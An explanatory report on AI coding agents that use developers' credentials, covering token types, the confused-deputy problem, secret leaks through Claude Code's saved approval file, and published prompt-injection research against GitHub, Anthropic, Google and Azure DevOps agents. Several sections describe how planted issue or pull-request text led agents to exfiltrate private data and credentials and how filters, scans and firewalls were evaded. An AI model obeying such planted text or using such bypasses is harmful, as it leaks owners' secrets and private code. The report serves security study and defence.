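# AI coding agents with developer tokens: credential exposure and the problem of attributing instructions

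## What developer tokens, coding agents and identity providers do

A coding agent is a language model in a software loop that reads files and messages, calls tools and changes code. To be of much use, it has to fetch a repository (a project's files and their history), run the tests and push (send) its changes back to the service that hosts the code, as a developer does. The service checks a credential, often an access token, to decide whether to accept the push. An access token is a string that a service accepts as proof that a request is authorised, usually for set permissions and a set time. An agent that works for a developer often uses that developer's token.

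Coding agents with developer tokens create a security problem because they act on text, and much of the text they read comes from people other than the developer. If a passage in a bug report leads an agent to push code, the push carries a valid token, so it looks to the hosting service like any other push by that developer.

### From sign-in to push

Suppose a developer's employer keeps its code on the hosting service GitHub and requires single sign-on, which lets staff use one company account for many services. An identity provider signs staff in and confirms their identity to those services. GitHub's *About authentication with single sign-on* describes what happens when the developer tries to open a private company repository in a browser. GitHub redirects her to the identity provider, where she signs in and is sent back to GitHub. GitHub records a link between her GitHub account and her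 company identity, and uses it to validate her membership of the organisation. The login lasts 24 hours unless the identity provider sets another period.

The identity provider passes an assertion to the other service. The *Glossary* of digital-identity terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an assertion as a statement that contains information about an authentication event (the sign-in) and can also include attributes of the person. The definition doesn't cover what the person, or a program on her machine, does afterwards.

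Git, the program that tracks and transfers versions of code, runs outside the browser and needs its own credential. A developer can get one through GitHub's command-line program. According to GitHub's manual page *gh auth login*, the program opens a browser for the sign-in, receives a token and keeps it in the operating system's credential store. If it finds no store or has trouble using one, it writes the token to a plain text file. The developer also needs an active single sign-on session when she authorises an app like this for the company's repositories. If she makes a token by hand, she has to authorise it for the organisation separately.

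When the developer pushes a change, Git retrieves the stored token and sends it to GitHub. GitHub checks that the token is genuine and still valid, and that its scope, the set of resources and operations it permits, covers writing to this repository. Her account must also have write access, because scopes can limit what a token allows but never add to the user's existing permissions, according to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*. If all these checks pass, GitHub accepts the push.

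Scopes can be very wide. The "repo" scope covers reading and writing code in public and private repositories, as well as webhooks, deployment statuses and collaborator invitations. Adding or changing the files that define automated jobs generally requires another scope, "workflow". A personal access token of the older, "classic" type needs at least the "repo" scope to work with the command-line program, so even the narrowest such token can write to every repository its owner can write to.

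### Authentication, authorisation and attribution

The sign-in is authentication. In NIST's definition, a claimant proves possession and control of an authenticator bound to an account, such as a password or security key, to show that they are the person the account belongs to. The check on the push is mainly authorisation, a decision to grant access that software typically makes by evaluating attributes.

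Attribution means assigning an action to whoever caused it. For a coding agent, this has to include the instruction source, which is where the direction that led to the action came from, such as the developer, planted text or the agent's own choice. NIST's glossary has no entry for attribution and, for the purposes of its guidelines, limits "subject" to natural persons. That was a reasonable simplification while the person signed in was usually the person typing.

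NIST staff have since begun to address this gap. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper for a planned project, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to ensure "non-repudiation for agent actions and binding back to human authorization". Non-repudiation means that a party cannot later credibly deny an action. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has released a summary of the replies and is still taking comments, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

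### Bearer tokens and other credentials

Many of the tokens discussed here are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, with no further proof of identity. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (RFC 6750; Jones and Hardt, 2012) sets the standard for their use on the web. OAuth is a protocol that lets a program act on someone's account without learning the password. The program gets the account owner's approval and exchanges it at an authorisation server for an access token. It then presents the token to the server that holds the resource, which validates the token and serves the request.

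The standard defines error codes for that server to use when it refuses a request because the request is malformed, the token is expired, revoked or otherwise invalid, or the token's scope is too narrow for the operation. It has no error code for a request made with a valid token by its intended holder but prompted by someone else's instructions.

GitHub alone accepts many kinds of credential. The table lists the main ones, with their lifetimes and associations from GitHub's credential reference.

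| Credential | Lifetime | Associated with |
|---|---|---|
| Personal access token, classic | Long-lived | User account |
| Personal access token, fine-grained | Up to one year, or no expiry | User account |
| OAuth app token | Long-lived | User account |
| GitHub App user token | 8 hours | User account |
| GitHub App installation token | 1 hour | The app's installation |
| User SSH key | Long-lived | User account |
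| Deploy key | Long-lived | Repository |
| Workflow token | Length of one job | Workflow run |

A developer creates a personal access token in her account settings and enters it when Git asks for a password. A browser sign-in like the one above usually produces an OAuth token. A code-hosting service gives a temporary workflow token to an automated job in a repository. GitHub's version can access only the repository that contains the workflow, according to GitHub's overview of authentication.

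To use an SSH key, a developer uploads the public half of a key pair to GitHub and keeps the private half. Her computer proves that it has the private key without sending it over the network. An SSH key is therefore not a bearer token, though a thief who copies an unprotected private key file can use it in much the same way. Developers also commonly hold cloud keys, which let programs start servers, read stored data or deploy software at a cloud provider. GitHub does not issue those keys, but an agent working on deployment code may well run on a machine that has them.

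Most of the credentials in the table are tied to a user account. A program that uses one of them acts under that user's name.

### The agent loop

Booth and colleagues describe how agents work in general. The system receives instructions, gathers more context from other resources, processes the results, may take an action and returns a response. The agent software and the model can exchange information many times during this process.

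A coding agent works in a loop. On each pass, the software around the model assembles the context from the agent maker's standing instructions, the developer's request and a record of what has happened so far. The model reads this and produces text, which may be an answer for the developer or a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and specifies what to do with it. The software executes the call and adds the result to the context, and the model reads again. An agent fixing a reported bug might fetch the report, open two source files, run the tests, read the error, edit a line, run the tests again and push, with a separate pass for each step. Some tools come with the agent, and others connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect an AI application to outside tools and data.

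The model does not need to see the token for any of this. It asks for a push, the software runs Git, and Git obtains the credential just as it does when the developer types the command herself. (How agents reach other credentials on the same machine is a separate matter.)

All of the context reaches the model as one stream of text. The software marks the parts so that the developer's request looks different from the contents of a file, and model makers train their models to respect the difference, but training doesn't guarantee that they will. By contrast, a program can send a database a query and a customer's name separately, and the database will not run the name as a query whatever it contains. A language model has no equivalent way to receive text that it can read but can never act on.

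Such a slot would not be easy to use in programming either, because an agent has to follow some of the instructions in the material it reads to do its job well. Setup files list commands for contributors to run, error messages include recommended fixes, and bug reports are requests, often from strangers, that the developer wants the agent to handle.

Indirect prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in content an agent reads, written by someone not entitled to direct it. Detection is hard because the same sentence can be routine in a maintainer's guide and an attack in an outsider's comment. Booth and colleagues ask which controls help prevent injection and which practices limit the damage when prevention fails.

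### The confused deputy

Computer security called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, was stored in a system directory called SYSX. Users could give it the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept a file in SYSX with statistics on how people used the programming language. To let it update that file, the operators had given it permission to write to any file in the directory.

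The company's billing records were also in SYSX. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy finds fault with each of the obvious fixes. The compiler cannot refuse to write to every file in another directory, because users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It cannot refuse the system directory by name, because that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users may have legitimate access to files there. A rule for the billing file alone would leave other sensitive files exposed. Hardy concludes that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and the operators who installed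 it, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found that some applications needed more than two.

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. Here the coding agent corresponds to the compiler, the developer's token to the permission on the directory, and the planted text to the file name. Like the operating system, the code host checks the permission, finds it valid and allows the write.

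The agent's case is worse than that of Hardy's compiler. Hardy's user could choose only which file the compiler wrote to, and it was clear which write was for the user and which was for the statistics. Someone who plants text for an agent can try to choose the whole operation, and the resulting tool call has no label showing which passage prompted it.

Hardy's remedy only partly carries over to coding agents. He proposed capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and authorise its use. A user who wanted output in a certain file would then have to supply the authority to write there. A coding agent with a capability for only one repository could not write to another, but it could still make a harmful change in the repository the developer meant it to work on.

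An agent may also misread its task and push changes that neither the developer nor an attacker wanted. The confused deputy problem does not cover this case, but the code host still receives the same kind of request.

### Using a token and disclosing it

A misdirected agent can do harm with a token in two ways. It can use the token in place to push code or read a private repository. It can also disclose the token by copying it somewhere another person can read it, such as a public comment or a server outside the company.

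In the bearer-token standard, Jones and Hardt call preventing token leaks the primary security consideration. Most of their advice follows from this, including encrypting the connection, keeping tokens out of web addresses because logs and browser histories retain them, and issuing tokens that last an hour or less. A leaked bearer token works from any computer until it expires or someone revokes it. GitHub automatically revokes personal access tokens that turn up in a public repository, and it lets anyone who has the value of such a token submit it for revocation.

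These measures protect much less against use in place. Encryption protects a push on its way to the code host whether or not the developer wanted it. A short token lifetime does little when software on the developer's machine renews the token, as GitHub's command-line program can now do with expiring credentials. Revoking the token prevents further pushes but does not undo those already made. However, the attacker never holds the token and can act only through the agent, while it keeps running and following the planted text.

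The two harms can also occur together. An agent might use a GitHub token, without revealing it, to publish a cloud key it has found in a file. In practice, an agent that can use a token may also easily disclose it. GitHub's command-line manual, *GH-AUTH(1)* (2024), lists a function that prints the stored token. Once an agent has run it, the token is part of the text the model reads, and the model can repeat it in anything it writes.

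## How coding agents come to hold a developer's credentials

A coding agent can get credentials in four ways. It can use those already on the developer's machine, connect to MCP servers that have their own tokens, run on a vendor's computers with access the developer has granted, or run as an automated job in a repository. In some of these cases the model can read the credential, and in others it can only make requests that use it. A credential that the model reads may end up in files and commits.

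| Route and credential | Who issues it | Where it sits | Can the model read it? | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's machine: command-line sign-in | Code host or cloud provider | Credential store or plain text file | Yes, if the agent prints it or opens the file | Often not until someone revokes it |
| Developer's machine: SSH key | The developer generates it | Key file, or the memory of an SSH agent | From an unprotected file, but not from the SSH agent | Usually never |
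| Developer's machine: password or API key | Database or online service | Environment variable or configuration file | Yes | Usually when someone changes it |
| MCP server: API key or OAuth token | The outside service | Server settings or the agent software's token store | Often, if it is in a local file | From hours to never |
| Hosted agent: GitHub App token | GitHub, once the developer or organisation approves | Vendor's computers | Depends on the vendor's design | 1 or 8 hours, renewable |
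| Repository job: workflow token | Code host | The job's environment | If one of the agent's tools can reach it | End of the job |
| Repository job: stored secret | The outside service | Code host's secret store, then the job's environment | If one of the agent's tools can reach it | When the owner replaces it |

### The developer's own machine

An agent that runs in a terminal or code editor normally runs under the developer's account. Unless something restricts it further, the operating system lets it open any file and start any program that she can. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026), who work on threat intelligence at Google, write that coding agents often have access to local files, command execution and external services. The agent can use the credentials she already has, including some she may have forgotten, without being issued its own.

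Signed-in command-line tools such as GitHub's are the simplest case, because the model normally receives only their output. Cloud providers' tools work similarly, though several keep their keys in a file in the developer's home directory, where the agent can read them.

An SSH agent is a helper program, unrelated to AI agents, that holds an unlocked private key in memory. It produces signatures for other programs without revealing the key. A coding agent can therefore use the key to push code, but the model cannot read the key from the helper. However, the key file usually stays on the same disk, and if the developer set no passphrase, the coding agent can read the key directly from the file.

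Environment variables and configuration files offer less protection. An environment variable is a named value that a program receives when it starts and usually passes on to the programs it starts. If a developer sets a database password this way before launching the agent, the agent and every command it runs receive the password. Many projects also keep these values in a plain text file called .env. An agent debugging a failed database connection has good reason to open that file, which puts the password in its context.

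Instructions and rules do not reliably keep an agent from reading files that contain secrets. The personal blog eve.gd (2026) argues that the guardrails in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are insufficient for such files and calls for stronger ways to deny access. *Claude Code can read your plaintext secrets*, by the blogger jankovd, explains that a developer can block Claude Code's file-reading tool from opening a given file, but the agent can also read files with shell commands, and there are too many of those to forbid one by one. A sandbox closes much of this gap by having the operating system limit the files and network addresses that every shell command can reach. jankovd still advises developers to keep plain-text secrets out of the repository.

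Many of these credentials last for years. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked secrets (passwords, keys and tokens) in code, retested leaked credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022. More than 64% of them still worked in January 2026, according to its annual report, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). An opinion column in SC Media describes API keys in environment variables, shared accounts with broad permissions and long-lived tokens as common shortcuts for teams that give agents access, but it gives no figures for how common they are.

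### Tokens for MCP servers

An MCP server gives an agent tools for using a particular service, for example to search a company's support tickets or query a database. The server needs a credential issued by that service.

If the server runs on the developer's machine, she typically pastes an API key into its settings, and the agent software passes the key to the server as an environment variable. For a remote server, she more often approves access in a browser through OAuth, and the agent software stores the resulting token and sends it with each request. The model needs only the tools' names and results, but a local server's settings are usually in a text file on the machine where the agent works, so the agent may well be able to open the file and read the key.

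The service also sets when the credential expires. A pasted API key may work until someone revokes it. An OAuth token often lasts a few hours, after which the software can renew it without asking the developer again.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes the list of allowed MCP servers as part of the shared settings that engineers check into source control. Anyone who writes a token directly into such a file gives it to everyone who can read the repository. GitGuardian's annual report covers leaks from MCP configuration as a separate topic. Anthropic also encourages developers to write their own MCP servers or use ones from providers they trust. The server's operator receives the credential and can do anything it permits.

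### Access granted to hosted agents

A hosted agent runs on its vendor's computers and works on a copy of the repository there, so it inherits nothing from the developer's machine. The code host issues tokens to the vendor after the developer authorises the vendor's app or her organisation installs it on certain repositories.

On GitHub, the vendor's app may act under the developer's name or its own, depending on the kind of token it gets. Even if each token expires quickly, the vendor can keep getting new ones, so the agent can keep its access until the developer or her organisation withdraws the approval.

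Whether the model can read the token depends on how the vendor built the service. If the token is on the machine where the agent runs its commands, one of those commands might print it. If a separate component pushes the commits, the agent never has the token (a later section covers credential brokers, which apply this idea more generally). Developers may also enter other secrets in the vendor's settings, such as a database password that the tests need. If the vendor exposes these as environment variables while the agent is working, the agent can read them just as it could on a laptop.

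### Credentials in repository jobs

A code host can also start an agent automatically, for example when someone opens a bug report or proposes a change. Besides its temporary workflow token, the job usually needs a longer-lived API key for the model, and it may also have keys for publishing packages or deploying to a cloud provider. The repository's owner gets these keys from each service and saves them in the code host's secret store. The host copies them into the job's environment at run time, and they remain valid after the job ends.

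Microsoft (2026) found that a model could read secrets of this kind in the Claude Code GitHub Action, a version of the agent for repository jobs. The software could remove secrets from the environment of the shell commands it ran, but its file-reading tool lacked this protection and could open a system file that lists the running program's environment variables. These variables included the key for Anthropic's model service and potentially other credentials available to the job. Anthropic blocked access to such files in version 2.1.128 after Microsoft reported the problem.

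This is the reverse of the gap jankovd described, where a rule covered the file-reading tool but not shell commands. In both cases the model could read a credential it was supposed only to use, because a restriction applied to one tool and not to another. Repository jobs are also more exposed to strangers than a laptop is, because anyone who can comment on a public project may be able to supply text that the agent reads.

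### How a secret spreads from the context

Once a secret is in the context, the agent software normally sends it back to the model on each later pass of the loop. Unless the model runs locally, the secret leaves the developer's machine every time.

The software may also keep its own record of the session. According to the developer blog rentierdigital, Claude Code writes a plain text file for each session, with every user message, reply, tool call and tool result on its own line. A password that appears once in a command's output therefore remains on disk after the session ends. The blog cites another developer who found five distinct secrets in 34 session files after about 30 days of use. One person's files can't establish a typical rate, but they show that ordinary work can leave secrets on disk.

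Some agents also keep memory files, which the software loads at the start of new work, or write handoff notes for whoever continues a task. A secret in one of these files can return to the context weeks later. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found exposed secrets in transcripts, memory files, and handoff and deployment notes on GitHub. Apiiro found more in the auto-approve settings of another product, VS Code Copilot.

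Most of the reported leaks come from a settings file in which Claude Code stores a developer's command approvals. The agent asks before it runs most shell commands, and the developer can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then saves a rule in `.claude/settings.local.json` inside the project. *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file*, a guide from GitLab, another code-hosting service, shows two saved rules. One is a general pattern that allows a test command with any options, and the other is an exact web request, including its access token.

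A token normally ends up in a saved rule because the model wrote it into the command, which means the token was already in the model's context. If the model had referred to an environment variable by name, the shell would have filled in the value when the command ran, and the saved rule would contain only the name.

The last step is a commit, which records a set of file changes in the repository. Claude Code adds the settings file to the developer's personal list of files that Git should ignore, to keep it out of commits. That list stays on one computer, so it gives no protection when someone clones the project on another machine. It also has no effect on a file that is already in the repository, and Apiiro also found that it does not cover a folder that becomes a repository later. A line in the project's own ignore list would be copied with the code, but Claude Code does not add one.

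### Apiiro's count of exposed settings files

Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories for copies of this file between 1 and 3 November 2026. It found 104,185 copies in 103,617 repositories, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. Of these, 1,122 (1.1%) contained real secrets, with 1,379 distinct secrets in total.

More than a third of the secrets gave direct access to a database, including 379 database passwords and 122 keys with service-level access to databases on the hosting platform Supabase. Apiiro also counted 23 keys for Amazon's cloud service and 43 SSH logins for public servers, some with the administrator's password. Only 42 of the secrets, about 3%, were tokens for GitHub, GitLab or the package registry npm. Most of the files belonged to individual developers, but 63 organisations had also exposed files, and one of them had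 published the owner password for a medical-records application's database.

The larger figure of 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories comes from a wider search, in which Apiiro also checked older versions of the settings file, a second settings file that teams share on purpose, and saved chat transcripts. A figure of 1,105 repositories also appears in accounts of the study. This seems to be the number of repositories that held the 1,122 files from the narrower search, since a repository can contain more than one copy.

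In 539 of those 1,105 repositories (49%), Claude was listed as a co-author of a commit that changed the settings file. This percentage does not apply to the 1,994 repositories in the wider count. Claude also may not have added the secrets in those commits, which may have changed other lines. Some of the agent's commits may lack the co-author label, because it is text in the commit message that Claude Code can add and a developer can remove.

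Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, gave a different explanation on the forum Hacker News. He argued that Claude Code tells Git to ignore the file when it creates it, so people must have created the exposed copies by hand and checked them in. GitGuardian's evidence goes against the claim that people created the files by hand. Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves a la vista de cualquiera en GitHub* (2026) reports that the company examined about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret inside a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt writes. This doesn't show who committed the files, but the gaps in the ignore list are a simpler explanation than thousands of handmade copies. Cherny also said that his team was looking into ways to prevent the problem, including basic secret scanning. Users had been reporting it since August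 2025.

Apiiro did not test whether the secrets still worked, although one organisation it contacted confirmed that its key was live. GitGuardian did test them in a separate count published on 9 November. According to Infobae, it found 31,088 distinct credentials in 23,276 projects, of which 5,343 (17%) worked when GitGuardian detected them. The total is far higher than Apiiro's mainly because GitGuardian covered everything developers uploaded between January 2025 and 7 November 2026, including files that had since disappeared. Monthly leaks peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell to 959 in October, but GitGuardian does not know why.

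UpGuard, another security company, had earlier analysed 18,470 public Claude settings files to see which permissions developers grant, and described such files as not containing credentials. But if Apiiro's rate of 1.1% applied to those files, about 200 of them would have contained credentials.

Standard scanning tools also miss many of these secrets. Two popular ones, gitleaks and TruffleHog, flagged 564 and 643 of Apiiro's 1,122 files respectively, and both missed 215. The tools search mostly for recognisable formats, such as the fixed prefix on a provider's keys, so they can miss a password that someone chose and an agent then typed into a command, which can look like any other word.

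The settings file can also leave the developer's machine without going through GitHub. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the security firm Lakera examined roughly 46,500 npm packages and found the file in 428 of them. Of those 428 files, 33 contained live credentials, or about one in 13. GitGuardian found 613 secrets in public images on Docker Hub, a service that distributes ready-to-run software. One token for the web-services company Cloudflare appeared in 559 versions of a single image.

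These leaks needed no attacker, unlike prompt injections, so a filter for malicious instructions would not have caught them. The developer approved a command she wanted, the software saved it to a file, and she or the agent later committed that file with the rest of the work. Similar accidents can expose other private material. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that coding agents posted more than 13,000 internal screenshots, including billing records, from over 300 organisations to public GitHub repositories.

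An attacker can still use a leaked credential later without going through the agent. Deleting the file is not enough, because the secret remains in the repository's history and in other people's copies. Apiiro advises developers to replace every credential the file has ever held before they clean up. GitLab's guide explains how to reject any push that adds the file, but that rule doesn't check changes to a copy already in the repository, so developers must first remove existing copies.

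### Leak rates in AI-assisted commits

GitGuardian's annual report covers all public commits on GitHub, whether people or software wrote them. The company counted 28,649,024 new secrets in those commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The number of secrets for AI services rose by 81%. In its press release, the company describes the spread of AI as accelerating the exposure of secrets.

But public commits grew even faster, rising 42.7% to 1.94 billion, according to the full report. Dividing secrets by commits gives about 1.6 secrets per hundred commits in 2024 and 1.5 in 2025. On these figures, developers leaked more secrets because they published more code.

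SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* reports that 3.2% of commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked secrets, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. This comparison does not control for the developer, the project or the volume of code.

Any of the three could account for part of the gap. Many people who use coding agents may be new to programming and would leak secrets more often with any tool. They may also be starting new projects, which need more passwords and keys than small changes to established ones. And an agent can write a lot of code in one commit. If Claude Code's commits were twice as long as average, and each line were as likely to contain a secret as a line written by a person, its rate per commit would be roughly double.

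Missing labels could bias the comparison in the other direction. An agent's commit without a co-author label counts only towards the baseline, so if such commits also leak secrets more often, the gap looks smaller than it is. A better test would compare commits by the same developers on the same projects, with and without an agent, and count secrets per line of code.

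## How text an agent reads leads to a push or the use of a secret

A prompt injection attack needs someone to plant text for the agent to read, unlike the leaks through Claude Code's settings file. Security researchers have shown that such attacks work against coding agents from Anthropic, Google, GitHub and OpenAI, but confirmed harm outside their tests is much rarer. The clearest case is an unauthorised release of the coding agent Cline in February 2026, though the published evidence doesn't prove that the intruder got in through an agent.

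### The attack chain

The attacks mostly follow the same sequence:

1. Someone writes text in a place where an agent will read it, such as a bug report.
2. The agent loads the text while working on a legitimate task.
3. The model treats part of the text as direction.
4. The agent makes a tool call that uses a valid credential.
5. The result leaves through a channel that the agent may use, such as a public comment.

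If the attacker only wants to change the code, the push is itself the result and nothing else has to leave.

On a public project, the first two steps take an attacker almost no effort. GitHub lets anyone with an account open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code), and many teams use agents to read these. Whether an attack succeeds therefore depends mostly on how the model responds to the text, what the credential permits and where the agent can send its output.

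A test by IBM researchers shows one reason why a model might follow an outsider's text. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes an authorised attempt in 2025 to break into a proprietary assistant for GitHub issues. When a developer tags an issue, the assistant reads the issue and its comments, finds the relevant code and suggests a fix. It can also write the fix and open a pull request. The researchers found that the assistant compared error messages in the issue with the code, and often relied on the issue when the two conflicted.

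An outsider could therefore report an invented error and include instructions to change the assistant's working copy of the code to match. Those changes didn't reach the real repository directly, but they influenced the fix the assistant proposed. A false error message is harder to filter out than an obvious command, since genuine bug reports often contain error messages, some of which are also wrong.

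The assistant gave detailed replies even when an injection failed, which made the attacker's work easier. It was also publicly accessible, so an attacker could practise on their own repository before trying a more valuable one.

### Private data through a public issue

In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025), the security company Invariant Labs reported a test in which an agent copied private information into a public repository. The agent used GitHub's official MCP server, which lets an agent read and change repositories through the user's GitHub account. The user had one public repository and several private ones. The attacker could only open an issue in the public repository, as any GitHub user can.

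The attacker's issue has no effect until the user asks the agent to look through the open issues, which is a normal request. The agent fetches them, follows the instructions in the planted one, reads the private repositories and puts what it found in a pull request on the public repository, where anyone can read it.

Invariant Labs ran the test with Claude 4 Opus in the Claude Desktop app. The public repository contained a simple Pac-Man game. Willison's commentary, also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*, reproduces part of the planted issue, which reads much like a friendly suggestion. It complains that the project's author is not widely recognised and asks for the project's documentation to say more about them, based on their other repositories. The agent's pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

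heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach the private repositories because the server worked through the user's account. The attack did not require a flaw in the server's code. The agent used the token where it was stored, so the attacker received the private data but not the token.

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, and a user who read the requests closely might have noticed the agent opening unrelated private repositories. However, Invariant Labs says that many users choose to always allow the calls and stop watching them. The same habit produced the saved "don't ask again" rules in Claude Code, but here it removes a chance to stop an attack.

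Willison calls the conditions for such a leak a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. An agent that lacks any one of them can't leak private data in this way. But the trifecta covers only data theft, and an agent with no private data and no outside connection could still make a harmful change to the code it is working on.

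Invariant Labs reports no response from GitHub. It argues that GitHub alone could not solve the problem by patching the server, because any agent that uses the server is exposed, whichever model it runs on. It recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would have stopped this leak because the agent had to read from one repository and write to another. It also recommends monitoring the agent's tool calls. Invariant Labs sells products for both, so it has a commercial interest in its view that training the model is not enough, though the test supports that view. It used only demonstration repositories and reports no attack on a real user.

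### Credentials leaked from repository jobs

An attacker can also make an agent disclose the credentials themselves. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), by the security researcher Aonan Guan, describes how he did this with three agents that work in GitHub's automated jobs. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped him extend the attack beyond the first agent, as SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* also reports. The name "Comment and Control" plays on "command and control", the term for the servers attackers use to direct malware. This attack needs no such server because GitHub carries both the instructions and the stolen credentials.

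The first agent was Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks pull requests for security flaws. It inserted each pull request's title directly into the model's prompt and did not limit which tools the model could use. Guan opened a pull request with instructions in its title. The agent ran commands that displayed the job's environment variables, then posted a comment that listed the Anthropic API key and the workflow token as a security finding. The credentials also appeared in the job's log, where an attacker could collect them without leaving anything visible in the discussion.

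Google's Gemini CLI Action worked in much the same way. It included the title, body and comments of an issue in the prompt, and after a series of planted messages the agent posted its own Gemini API key publicly on the issue.

GitHub's Copilot agent was better protected. A developer assigns an issue to it, and it opens a pull request with a proposed fix. GitHub had added three safeguards around the model: a filter that removed sensitive environment variables from the agent's shell, a scan for secrets in each commit before the push, and a firewall that limited network connections. Guan got past all three:

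- The filter covered the shell but not other programs in the same job, which still had the credentials in their environments.
- The scan looked for recognisable token formats, and the agent saved the credentials in a form that did not match them.
- The firewall had to allow connections to GitHub, because the agent's job was to push code there.

The agent committed a file containing four credentials to its pull request, where the attacker could download it. The gap in the filter resembles the one Microsoft found in the Claude Code GitHub Action.

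#### What the attacker needs and gets

In the first two attacks, opening a pull request or an issue can start the job, so nobody on the project has to do anything. But by default, GitHub doesn't give secrets to jobs started by a pull request from a fork, an outsider's copy of the repository. Guan says some repositories do give these jobs secrets, but he doesn't say how many. The default doesn't cover jobs started by opening an issue.

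The Copilot attack works only if a person assigns the issue to the agent. Guan put the instructions in a hidden comment, which the agent receives but GitHub's web page does not display, so the person assigning the issue sees only a harmless request.

The stolen credentials differ in how long a thief can use them. Someone who reads a workflow token in a comment may have little or no time to use it before the job ends, whereas someone who steals an API key for a model service can run up charges until the owner replaces the key. Guan's list of exposed credentials also includes any other secret a maintainer has made available to the job.

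#### The vendors' responses

Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10 and paid Guan $100. It blocked one of the commands he had used and added security advice to the documentation, but said that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan objects that other commands have the same effect as the blocked one. He recommends instead giving each agent a short list of permitted tools, so that a code-review agent can run shell commands only if it needs them.

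Google paid $1,337. GitHub at first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan then used the product's code to show that GitHub had designed the filter to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid him $500. It called the exposure a known consequence of the current design and said it was looking for ways to add further restrictions.

None of the three companies published a security advisory or assigned a CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of software flaws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. Projects often set their jobs to use one fixed version of a tool, and Guan told The Register that he knew of users who had stayed on a vulnerable version (Lyons, 2026, *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*). Without a public notice, those users may not know that they should update. Guan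 describes tests and reports no theft from a real project.

### Read access across an organisation

A repository job that has permission to read private code can expose that code without disclosing any credential. In *GitLost* (July 2026), Sasi Levi of the security company Noma Security described such a leak from GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product that lets teams write automated jobs in plain language for a model to carry out. The job he tested started when someone assigned an issue. It read the issue's title and body, could post a comment in reply, and had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

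The researchers opened an issue in a public repository and made it look like a request from a vice president of sales who had just met a customer. An automation assigned the issue, which started the job. The agent then fetched the README files (introductory documents) from the public repository and a private one, and posted their contents as a public comment.

Levi writes that an attacker needs no access or credentials, though opening the issue does require a GitHub account, which anyone can create. No developer had to ask the agent for anything or approve its actions, which makes this attack easier than the one on the GitHub MCP server.

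The attack depends on wider read access than a standard workflow token provides. With the standard token, the same issue could still have made the agent post an unwanted comment, but the agent couldn't have fetched the private file. Teams have a reason to grant wider access, since an agent can answer more questions if it can read the company's other projects. But any stranger who can trigger the job may then be able to ask those questions too.

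GitHub had guardrails that were supposed to prevent such leaks. Levi tried repeated variations, and a small change in wording was enough to make the model reframe its answer instead of refusing. A public issue tracker gives an attacker many chances to do this, because each new issue is another attempt. (The success rates of such attempts are the subject of the next section.)

Eykholt and colleagues saw a related weakness in their second test, which covered a platform where customers build their own agents. The model wrote and ran code that the testers requested, even though it had identified the code as potentially unsafe. The testers gave the instructions directly, so this was not an indirect injection.

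Noma's published evidence is a workflow run and an issue in a repository under Levi's own account. It confirms that the leak worked in a test but does not show that anyone used it against another organisation.

### Hidden text and human approval

The Azure DevOps attack shows how an insider with little access can use a colleague's permissions. Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and managing software projects, has an official MCP server. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reports that an attacker who can open a pull request in one project can put instructions in a comment within the pull request's description. The web page does not display the comment, but the MCP server passes it to the agent.

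In the researchers' demonstration, a developer asked an agent to review the pull request. The agent read the hidden instructions, accessed an automated pipeline in another project, retrieved confidential wiki pages from that project and posted them on the attacker's pull request. The attacker had no access to the second project, but the developer did, and the agent acted with the developer's permissions throughout, so its activity appeared to be authorised. Reviewers are often senior staff with access to many projects, which makes their agents particularly useful to an attacker with access to only one.

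Microsoft already had a defence called spotlighting, which marks untrusted content so that a model can more easily distinguish it from instructions. The server used it for wiki pages and pipeline content but not for pull request descriptions, where the attack began. The researchers noted that spotlighting makes injection harder but does not rule it out, so using it for the descriptions too would not make the agent safe. Microsoft acknowledged the report and assessed its priority.

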